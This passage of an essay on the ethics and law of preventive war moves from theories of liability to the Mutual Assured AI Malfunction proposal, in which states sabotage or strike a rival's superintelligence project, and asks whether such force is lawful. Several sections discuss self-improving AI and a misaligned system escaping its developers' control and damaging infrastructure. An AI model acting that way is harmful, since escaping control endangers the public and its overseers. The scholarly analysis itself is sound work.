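David Rodin also connects the loss of immunity with what an attacker has done, and gives fault a central place. According to a review of his book *War and Self Defense* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, some attackers keep their immunity because their agency is so impaired that the attack does not reflect their own dispositions, but those who attack under duress can lose it. A soldier in barracks has not attacked, so it is hard to see how he could have lost his immunity on this account, even if he would later fight willingly. In *Justifying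 Harm* (2011), Rodin treats liability and lesser evil as two forms of proportionality that work under different conditions, so even when someone is liable, the harm must still be weighed.

#### A plotter who has not yet acted

McMahan tests the objection with two imaginary cases in his 2006 essay. In one, a five-year-old boy has genes that make it more than 99 per cent likely that he will become a serial killer. He torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to lock him away for life, but that this would wrong him, and that we would have to make his life as normal and happy as we could.

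In the other case, an illness will paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you cannot move, and you find his plan worked out in his diary. He persuades the police that you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now. The enemy may be less certain to kill than the boy is, but he has made himself responsible for your danger, so any harm needed to remove it should fall on him.

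I find the case of the plotter convincing, and it shows that imminence is not always a moral requirement. McMahan goes further and thinks the man would be liable even if he had done no more than form the intention to kill you. In the later essay he extends this to someone who is still considering a murder, even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that he will commit it. This is much harder to accept, because killing ten such people would, on average, prevent one murder and kill nine people who would have decided against it. McMahan concedes that the point makes no difference in practice, because nobody can detect an intention with no outward sign.

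In a war the plotters are political leaders. McMahan wrote that they are not usually feasible targets, and that killing them could weaken the convention against assassination. The opening strikes of 2026 killed Iran's Supreme Leader, so the objection about feasibility is now weaker. But a leader is liable to be killed only if he is responsible for a wrongful threat, and a long history of hostility does not show that he has decided to attack.

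#### Conscripts

Conscripts are harder to judge because they usually know nothing about their leaders' plans. In *Comment on Michael Doyle’s Tanner Lectures* (2007), McMahan imagines an American soldier killing a soldier at a Swedish army base. That would be murder, so wearing a uniform cannot by itself make someone liable to attack. The fact that someone will fight later is not enough either. In a long war, pupils in their last years of school may be certain to fight once they are called up, but it would still be wrong for the enemy to kill them now.

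McMahan's answer is that soldiers in peacetime can be liable when three conditions hold:

- They chose to join the armed forces, or to let the state conscript them.
- They would obey an order to fight.
- Their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war unless someone prevents it.

A conscript who could have refused and gone to prison still made a choice, so he bears some responsibility, though less than a volunteer, while someone whom recruiters dragged away at gunpoint bears none. McMahan therefore thinks that attacking soldiers with little responsibility requires a graver danger than attacking soldiers who willingly joined the army of a known aggressor.

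This makes liability depend heavily on luck. Two recruits may enlist for the same good reasons, but only one becomes liable, because only his leaders are secretly planning a war. McMahan accepts this and compares the soldier with a careful driver whose car swerves towards a pedestrian after a freak event. If either the driver or the pedestrian has to die, he thinks it should be the driver, because she chose to do something that puts others at a small risk. But her car is already out of control, whereas the soldier still has to decide whether to fight. McMahan therefore holds the soldier liable only if he *would* obey an order to fight. An attacker can predict that for an army, but not for any one soldier in it.

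Some of the soldiers would have retired before the war, and a few would have refused to take part. McMahan thinks an attacker could justify their deaths as a foreseen side effect, like the deaths of civilians near a military target, if the numbers were proportionate.

The third condition is the most likely to fail. If the government was not planning an unjust war, none of its soldiers is liable, whatever they would have done under orders. A strike based on a false alarm therefore kills only people who still had a right not to be killed, and in the example above, two in three strikes are based on false alarms.

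#### Weapons scientists

Israel killed nuclear scientists in its first strikes of June 2025. Scientists usually contribute more to a threat than conscripts do, and they are more likely to know what they are building. But under McMahan's criterion, they are liable only if they are responsible for a threat of *wrongful* harm. A physicist who builds a warhead for a planned war of aggression is clearly liable, while one who builds the same warhead for a government that will use it only to deter an invasion probably is not. Their liability therefore depends on what other people intend to do with their work, which a foreign intelligence agency may know very little about.

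A preventive strike is easier to justify if the project it targets is itself wrong. McMahan argues that if Iraq had held forbidden weapons in 2003, possessing them could have made it liable to preventive action, because the weapons would have been both evidence of a future attack and a means of carrying it out. By the same reasoning, a scientist who knowingly works on a banned weapon is easier to hold liable than one who does research his country is entitled to do. Liability still depends on the attack being necessary, so killing the scientist is not justified if sabotage or the loss of foreign supplies would stop the project.

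McMahan also thinks there is a "very strong case" that Israel's raid on Osirak was legitimate. He relies partly on the mistaken claim that it caused no casualties. He admits that Israel had no reason to fear a particular attack at a specific time, so Iraq's leaders were not much like the plotter with the diary. His point that Israel's target was a facility is stronger. A strike that destroyed equipment and killed nobody would avoid most of the objection from liability, though the attacker would still be responsible for the consequences.

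### Buchanan and Keohane's checks before and after a strike

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, start from the basic human rights of everyone, not only the citizens of the threatened state. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they assume that force is sometimes permissible to stop massive violations of those rights, and see a case for using it before such violations begin. But they hold that preventive war can be justified only within an institution that protects weak countries from unjustified attack and also takes account of the cost of doing nothing. Their scheme works as follows:

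1. A state that wants to strike makes a contract with a diverse group of states. Without it, nobody may authorise the strike.
2. The state presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate what it does.
3. If the Council blocks the strike, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after the use of force.
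4. After a strike, the impartial body examines whether the supporters and opponents told the truth and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Depending on the findings, either the states that attacked or the states that opposed the attack face sanctions.

The fifth step is unusual because it could also penalise a government that dismisses good evidence to protect an ally. The system is much more demanding than Article 51, under which the state that used force reports on its own actions and an unfavourable report has no stated consequences.

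A powerful state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets beforehand, as was arranged in the 1981 agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto an unfavourable finding. To prevent this, they adopt Thomas Franck's idea that the Council agree at the start to treat votes on the impartial body, its report and any penalties as procedural votes, which cannot be vetoed. If the body found an invasion unjustified, the occupying power would keep its duties to the population but lose much of its freedom to make decisions.

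These steps would help with false alarms, because outsiders would check the evidence a second time and a government that expects a penalty for exaggerating has a reason to drop its weaker cases. After a strike, investigators can search the ruins to find out whether a weapon existed, but they cannot observe whether its owner would have used it. Historians who have Iraqi records still disagree about what would have happened without the raid on Osirak. The scheme would therefore catch false claims about weapons more reliably than false claims about intentions, and most preventive strikes depend on claims about intentions.

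*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, disputes their argument that preventive force may sometimes be justified. McMahan's objection also applies to any scheme of this kind, because a careful committee can be sure that a danger is serious and still authorise killing people who have done nothing wrong. To meet this objection, the committee would have to ask what the target's leaders had planned or prepared, much as conspiracy law punishes people for planning a crime. That would rule out strikes on a country that had merely acquired a dangerous capability.

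### Doyle's four standards

Michael Doyle, an American scholar of international relations, would let a state act alone in rare cases. A Cato Institute review of his book *Striking First* (2008) quotes his complaint that the existing rules "do not leave enough time" for legitimate self-defence. But he also thinks that vague standards of prevention are too likely to serve the interests of the state that applies them, so he proposes four:

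- **Lethality** is the loss of life to expect if nobody removes the threat. Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* adds the loss of goods.
- **Likelihood** is the probability that the threat will materialise.
- **Legitimacy** covers the traditional tests of proportionality and necessity, and whether the state has deliberated properly about its response.
- **Legality** concerns how the situation and the proposed response stand in law.

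Doyle believes the Bush doctrine's arguments would have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they acquired nuclear weapons. Neither country has since used one in war, so as far as anyone can tell, both attacks would have been catastrophic responses to false alarms.

His own standards would not automatically have prevented them. A government that only multiplies lethality by likelihood can justify almost any strike by imagining a large enough disaster, since a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain loss of 10,000 lives. The legitimacy standard has to prevent this, mainly by requiring the government to show that nothing less than force would work.

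McMahan agrees with most of Doyle's account but would add liability as a fifth standard. He points out that none of Doyle's examples, which include the sanctions on South Africa, the blockade of Cuba and the strike on Osirak, involved deliberate attacks on people who could not plausibly be liable. We can therefore learn little from them about a preventive war, in which soldiers would be the main targets.

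The Cato Institute review also criticizes Doyle for having no standard for whether a government followed the right procedures or consulted the right institutions. This is a serious gap because, although his four standards set out what a government should consider, the government that wants to strike still estimates the threat's lethality and likelihood. Buchanan and Keohane do provide outside judges, but those judges may never agree to meet.

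### Too slow, or too weak?

A distant danger will often leave weeks or months to present evidence before a preventive strike, so the need for speed is less of a problem than it first appears. Buchanan and Keohane accept that waiting has disadvantages. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 Germany was harder to stop.

The need for secrecy is harder to deal with. A government that explains to fifty others why it wants to bomb a reactor also warns the owner, who can move equipment, strengthen air defences or hide the material underground. The raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 both relied on surprise. A small panel could examine the evidence in private, but then other states would have to trust the panel, and the scheme would lose some of the public scrutiny that makes it attractive.

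It is also unclear why a strong state would join. *The "Bush doctrine"*, a law journal article, argues that the Security Council is powerless whenever the great powers disagree, and notes that states have fought dozens or even hundreds of wars without its permission. A government that can already strike alone has little reason to deposit money and risk a penalty. Buchanan and Keohane can point to shared costs as an incentive. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, whereas the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost of Iraq when they wrote. That might persuade a government planning a long war, but it is a weaker incentive for one planning a single air raid, which is cheap.

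The coalition of democracies is meant to bypass a deadlocked Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of such a coalition in their work on humanitarian intervention. Governments outside it would have little reason to accept its verdict, and its members would often be allies of the state that wanted to strike.

There is also a case for leaving the Council deadlocked. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". He thought it safer for the Council to be unable to act when the great powers are in sharp conflict. A coalition that overrides a veto may prevent a disaster if the dangerous project belongs to a small state with no protector, but its approval won't stop a great power from fighting back if the project is its own.

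## Proposals to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

A great power that feared a rival's AI project could not count on the Security Council, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto action against themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect such a state to turn to sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and recommend it to deter bids for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their prediction resembles an older explanation of why states go to war when both would gain from peace.

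### Why a declining state may fight now

The American political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why governments fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers, which Robert Powell later developed, was the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.

In a simple example, two states dispute something worth 1 to each. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 after its rival's technological breakthrough. Each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, whoever wins.

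- By fighting today, the declining state can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
- After the breakthrough, the rival can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it will concede at most 0.4 to avoid one.

The declining state fights because war now would give it 0.6, while waiting would leave it with 0.4. War now would leave the rival with only 0.2, so both would do better with a permanent split of 0.7 to 0.3. The rival might sign such a treaty sincerely. But after the breakthrough it could get 0.6 by force, so it would demand new terms, and no court could hold it to the old ones.

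A high cost of war can keep the peace. The declining state gains from fighting only if the fall in its chance of winning (here 0.4) exceeds the two sides' combined costs (here 0.2). If war cost each side 0.25, the declining state would get 0.45 from fighting and could get up to 0.55 from waiting. Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by raising its cost, but a superintelligence might weaken their effect. If the rival expected to win with certainty and at no cost after its breakthrough, it would concede nothing, and the declining state would gain from fighting now as long as the war cost it less than 0.7.

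So far the breakthrough has been certain. Now let it happen with probability *q*. If it fails, the balance of power stays as it is, and the rival can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war. It will then concede up to 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth

*0.4q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.4q*

to the declining state. This is less than 0.6 only if *q* is above 0.5, so striking pays only if the breakthrough is more likely than not.

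That threshold assumes a generous rival, one that always concedes as much as it can without preferring war. A tougher negotiator makes an early strike more attractive:

| What the rival concedes | Without the breakthrough | After the breakthrough | Striking pays if *q* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The most it would accept | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between the two limits | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
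| The least that avoids a war | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

A state that strikes whenever *q* is just above 0.25 will hit a false alarm nearly three times in four.

Sabotage is attractive because it involves smaller losses than war. If *q* is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.56, so the declining state would rather fight. But suppose covert sabotage involves a loss of 0.05 and halves the chance of a breakthrough to 0.3. Sabotage is then worth 0.8 − 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.63, more than either war or waiting, provided the rival does not respond with war.

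Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. This result assumes they race only once. In a repeated game, each country can punish the other's sabotage later, which may be enough to sustain cooperation. But if a breakthrough would end the contest, there may be no later round for punishment.

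### From covert sabotage to strikes on data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make both a prediction and a recommendation. They predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects", in a passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes, and they think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also recommend that governments make this standoff more orderly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, defend four premises:

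1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and perhaps neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors.
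4. Rivals can disrupt the work. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

The second premise is the commitment problem, with the added danger that the rising state may not control its own weapon.

An attacker would begin with covert interference, such as cyberattacks that spoil an AI system's training. If the project continued, the attacker could move on to physical damage and finally to strikes on data centres. With each step, the attacker would show growing alarm and leave time to negotiate before the next.

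The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state instead disables its rival's project without first being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call both pre-emption. But such sabotage is preventive, like the raid on Osirak, because no attack needs to be imminent.

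Inspection is meant to make the standoff safer over time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technology that confirms where AI chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt their projects without a way to detect and stop cheating, and they think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspectors. In the worked example, a state that puts *q* at 0.6 gains from sabotage. But if inspectors show that the true figure is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.72, more than either war (0.6) or sabotage (0.71).

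### Would a superintelligence be decisive?

A rival would have little reason to risk war over a superintelligence that gave its sole owner only a modest advantage. Most available assessments of that advantage concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a weaker technology that would match people across a wide variety of tasks. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* treats a decisive weapon as a real possibility, for example a first cyberattack that cripples an enemy's defences. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more sceptical. It accepts that AGI might far outperform people at finding weaknesses in computer networks, but notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine.

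Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and that this might be too expensive or fail.

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominance. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that states can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal might miss dozens of warheads. He and Peter Wildeford earlier argued that the United States and China were only months apart in AI, which makes an overwhelming lead less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI systems do AI research at machine speed, could turn the leader's advantage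 of months into a very large one. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so this is a conjecture.

MAIM depends on rivals believing that a superintelligence would be decisive. A government that wrongly believes this might still attack, and one that dismisses the idea will do nothing even if the danger is real. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters run Chinese policy, the United States may face less sabotage than MAIM predicts.

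### Can rivals see how close a project is?

Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside it. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, fears that a sudden jump in capability could catch governments unprepared.

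Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage work. States cannot enforce a limit on a rival's AI development if they cannot measure how far it has progressed.

Their point about weak security is a better reply, because foreign intelligence services that can read a laboratory's files may learn much more than a satellite can show. Delaney agrees that China will probably follow American research closely, but adds that knowing what a laboratory has built is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do.

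Whether MAIM works also depends on the speed of a recursion. David Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Delaney points out that a very slow recursion would also be a problem for MAIM, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to frighten anyone. MAIM therefore works best at a middling pace, which no government can be sure of getting. CNAS adds that the arrival of AGI may not be a single event or observable by outsiders.

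### Does sabotage buy more than delay?

Rehman and his colleagues doubt that the threat of attack would deter a determined government. The government would lose its project whether it gave the project up or a rival destroyed it, so it may as well continue and hope to escape attack.

This is a serious objection, but it assumes that stopping means giving up everything. MAIM is mainly supposed to deter a recursion, and a government that avoided one could keep its ordinary AI industry. Strikes on data centres would put that industry at risk as well. The threat could still fail if superintelligence seemed valuable enough. Suppose leaders value a world with a superintelligence of their own ten times as much as one in which they keep only ordinary AI. If an attack would leave them with nothing, racing is worthwhile when their chance of escaping one is above one in ten.

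Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may not stop a state that is determined to race. They argue that sabotage would still slow the state down, push it towards safer methods and force it to divert money from research to protection. They want only to delay dangerous projects for some years, which is useful if governments use the time to agree on a more stable system with inspections.

The nuclear cases support both sides. The raids on Iraq and Syria hit a few buildings in known places, and advanced AI currently depends on large sites that are also hard to hide. But Iraq responded with a secret programme, and a state whose data centres were attacked might likewise build underground or spread the work across many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such protection would take a lot of time and effort. They may be right, but their comparison with Iran is a problem for their argument,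 because the attacks of June 2025 ended much of the inspection they want MAIM to encourage.

### Where is the red line?

Deterrence normally requires the other side to know what would provoke a response. Several critics object that MAIM has no clear red line. Delaney explains how a state could exploit this by adding a little computing power at a time, so that no single step would seem worth a war.

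Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an intelligence recursion. They think disruption is clearly justified once a huge number of AI systems are engineering the next generation on their own. They also argue that a line need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney similarly notes that nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever fire.

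These comparisons show that a state can be vague about how it will respond to a provocation, but they are less helpful when nobody can tell whether the provocation has happened. Everyone notices a blackout, and radar operators can track an aircraft. But a recursion may develop over months inside a company, as people approve fewer and fewer of the decisions, and two governments could disagree in good faith about whether it has begun.

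Hendrycks and Khoja add that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, but they also say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Fear of anonymous sabotage may well discourage a project. Anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send a message, though, because the victim may blame a software fault or the wrong country. An attacker that wants its rival to understand the warning will usually have to admit the attack, which gives the rival someone to retaliate against.

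### Does the threat invite war?

Delaney sees fear of retaliation as a major reason China might not attack American data centres, particularly if the United States had publicly promised to respond. The equipment in these data centres increasingly supports the economy and the armed forces, so a strike meant as a limited warning could look like the start of a larger war. He also notes that states routinely carry out cyberattacks, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with current practice.

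Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a state trying to dominate the world is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. They expect other governments to accept this view as the danger becomes clearer, much as they came to accept mutual assured destruction. The claim of self-defence has little support in existing law unless the project amounts to an armed attack or an imminent one. The leading state would probably call its project defensive too, and its generals would know only that someone had damaged their computers.

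Hendrycks and Khoja also insist that conflict is unavoidable if rational states race without cooperation. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or copying its rivals' work. On this view, data centres that are vulnerable to sabotage make war less likely, because they give rivals an option short of war. They therefore advise governments not to protect their projects so heavily that other states become alarmed.

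That advice is risky because weak security also helps criminals and terrorists steal powerful models. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose nearly the opposite. Drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an enemy would gain less by attacking it and American progress could continue. Their plan offers better protection against a rival tempted by an easy target than against one afraid of what the United States will do with a superintelligence. The fearful rival would still be in decline and would have fewer ways to stop it short of war.

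A government will find it hard to choose between making its data centres resilient and leaving them open to attack without knowing why a rival would attack. Resilience is the better policy if the rival mainly sees an opportunity, but a rival acting out of fear needs some assurance about the project itself. Inspections could provide that assurance without requiring the government to leave its data centres exposed.

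### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He imagines the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, though he says the same logic applies to other pairs of rivals.

| Claim | Probability | A reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence | about 70% | Chinese leaders may not take such forecasts seriously |
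| If so, China will act, and delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | It may fear retaliation, or hope to catch up instead |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | Its leaders may think China is bluffing, or be unwilling to look weak |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points increases the result to 39 per cent.

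Delaney's second claim also requires China to carry out an attack that works. If Washington held back because it expected sabotage, MAIM would have succeeded without an attack. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose for this reason not to race, at least visibly, but he leaves that outcome out of his multiplication. The 25 per cent is therefore better read as the chance of a confrontation that slows American AI than as the chance that deterrence works.

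On the separate question of whether MAIM is desirable, Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that nobody stops. People who think researchers will need many more years to make a superintelligence safe may accept some risk of war to gain that time, but those who expect researchers to solve the problem in time, or who fear nuclear war most, probably will not. Delaney finds some common ground in research on inspection methods and AI safety, which would be useful in all three cases.

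### The proposal to rehearse stopping China

American writing about MAIM usually concerns a Chinese attack on the United States, but *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, also considers the reverse. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, recommends that American officials rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to work out when and how they might intervene. He also wants the US government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

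Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on what a "laggard state" might do. It could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His last option is to attack with missiles and bombs. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he calls this the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

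Stokes proposes that officials study military strikes, not that they carry them out, so the TechRadar headline makes him sound more eager for war than he is. CNAS says it makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive, although TechRadar and Wilkins write that Stokes treats it as inevitable. It assumes that AGI has arrived or soon will only to explore the consequences. Stokes also recommends setting up diplomatic channels with China and finding better ways to track the computing power and performance of advanced AI.

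An exercise of this kind could be useful because it would force officials to say what evidence they would need before acting. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar RAND exercises, in which participants face a sudden crisis over AGI and work through it with a simulated National Security Advisor. But rehearsing an attack can also make it seem more normal, and Chinese officials who learn of the exercise cannot be sure that it is only a rehearsal.

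Stokes's choice of AGI as the trigger is harder to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support threats of sabotage, consider the term "AGI" too poorly defined to shape a rival's expectations. CNAS defines it as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, and experts could argue for years about whether a system qualifies. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. An American attack might therefore destroy a project that was never meant to produce AGI.

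TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. If fear of a rival's AI is enough to justify an attack, it would seem to be, and China would have the stronger case if the United States were ahead. Luban saw this problem in any general permission for preventive war.

TechRadar reports that Iran hit Amazon data centres with missiles during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but because the fighting had already started, they are little evidence of how a nuclear power would react to such an attack in peacetime.

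### China's reaction and the September dialogue

Chinese commentators condemned the CNAS report rather than reading it as a call for stable deterrence. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stresses the think tank's links to official Washington and raises the concern that such ideas could become policy. It also warns that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids a strategic threat. The Chinese news site Guancha ran a report in September 2026 with a headline calling the idea reckless in the extreme, and warned that it would push technological competition towards open war.

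These press commentaries suggest that the change in norms Hendrycks and Khoja predicted had made little progress a year later, though they do not show what the Chinese government would do. A government that regards such strikes as terrorism is unlikely to see the first act of sabotage as an invitation to negotiate.

Other Chinese writers emphasise shared danger. An essay from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that one country cannot manage the worst risks of advanced AI alone, and that AI safety should be an important subject in high-level talks with the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a state could lose control of its own superintelligence. If both governments believed this, each would have a reason to slow down even without a threat from its rival.

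The United States and China had begun arranging talks before the CNAS report came out. CNAS notes that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. On 25 September, after another summit, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

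The incident channel could reduce one of the dangers of covert sabotage. If an important AI project failed without explanation, officials could ask the other government about it before deciding whether to retaliate, though they might not believe the answer. The commitment problem is harder to solve by talking, because each government would still need some way to check what the other was building.

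## Whether building a dangerous AI could justify force in law

Suppose one great power is training an AI system that may become a superintelligence, and a rival wants to destroy the data centre before training ends. A veto would stop the Security Council from authorising the strike, so the rival would have to plead self-defence, as Israel did after bombing Osirak.

### Is training an armed attack, or a threat of one?

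Training an AI system consists of calculations on chips, usually in the developer's own country. The finished system may be very dangerous, but the calculations injure nobody abroad, so they lack the "scale and effects" that the International Court of Justice looks for in an armed attack. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, examined China's AI research in *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023). In a summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they call it "extremely unlikely" that this research is a use of force against the United States or an imminent armed attack. They had ordinary AI research in mind, but training a more powerful system also harms no other country unless the system escapes or its developers use it.

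Article 2(4) of the Charter also forbids *threats* of force, and some preparations for war may qualify. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, gives military manoeuvres, war propaganda and moving ammunition to a border as examples. A government that promised to disarm its neighbours with a superintelligence unless they gave up territory would be threatening force. Most AI projects come with no such demand. Even an unlawful threat does not give the victim a right to strike first, because Article 51 requires an armed attack.

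### Deliberate use and loss of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics mostly discuss the fear that a rival will build a superintelligence and use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) separates this from the fear that the rival will build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Either fear could lead a state to sabotage the project, but the two have different legal consequences.

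If a government plans to use its AI system against a neighbour, the neighbour may find evidence of the plan, which could eventually support a claim of anticipatory self-defence. If the danger is that the developers will lose control of the system, there may be no such plan, because the developers are trying to prevent the same disaster. Their project is more like a badly run chemical plant near a border. An explosion could kill thousands of people in the next country, but that country is not under attack, so it cannot bomb the plant in self-defence.

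The answer may change once an escaped system starts doing damage. If it were destroying another country's power grid, that country could hardly be expected to wait for proof that somebody had intended it. But the injured country would have to show that the developing state was responsible, or rely on a right of self-defence against attackers that no state has sent. The Court left open in the Congo case whether that right exists. Necessity is also harder to prove when the feared harm is an accident, because the developing state would suffer too and is therefore more likely to stop if warned with good evidence.

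### When would an attack be imminent?

| Stage of the project | Strict reading | Last-window reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builders put up the data centre | Force unlawful | Force unlawful |
| Developers train the system | Force unlawful | Unlawful unless an attack with the system is almost certain and this is the last chance to stop it |
| The system works, but leaders have not decided to use it | Force unlawful | Force unlawful |
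| Leaders order an attack and prepare it | Disputed, since some strict readers think far-advanced preparations begin an attack | Lawful if this is the last chance |
| The system starts disabling the rival's defences | Lawful if grave enough to be an armed attack | The same |

The second stage is the hardest for the last-window reading. Suppose a spy copies a signed order to disarm the rival as soon as the system works. The order is good evidence of the commitment that Schmitt's test requires, but the attack must also be almost certain, and nobody knows whether the training will succeed. If the training has a 30 per cent chance of producing a powerful enough system, and the leaders are 90 per cent likely to carry out their order, the chance of an attack is only 27 per cent.

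The rival's best argument for relaxing the test is that a system able to disable the rival's nuclear forces within hours might leave it no preparations to see and, soon after the attack began, nothing to defend itself with. But relaxing the test would allow force on a probability well below one half, even with documentary proof of hostile intent, which a real government would seldom have.

Hendrycks and Khoja use "imminent" more loosely. They expect powerful nations to see a rival with sole access to a superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence", and write that states would disrupt any project they perceived that way. This prediction may be right, but in law, possessing a superintelligence is not an imminent attack. Under the Court's "strict and objective" test of necessity in *Oil Platforms*, a state cannot rely on its own perception.

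### The claim that a bid for dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They reason that sole control of a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, so seeking it is already coercive, and that a rival threatening sabotage is only defending a balance of power.

Under existing law, the argument fails where it moves from coercion to self-defence. The Charter makes self-defence depend on an armed attack, not on an "act of war", which is an older expression. Gaining power over a rival, even overwhelming power, is not an armed attack. If it were, the Soviet Union could have treated the American atomic bomb project as an attack in 1944, a year before anyone had a bomb. In *Nicaragua* the Court said that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted.

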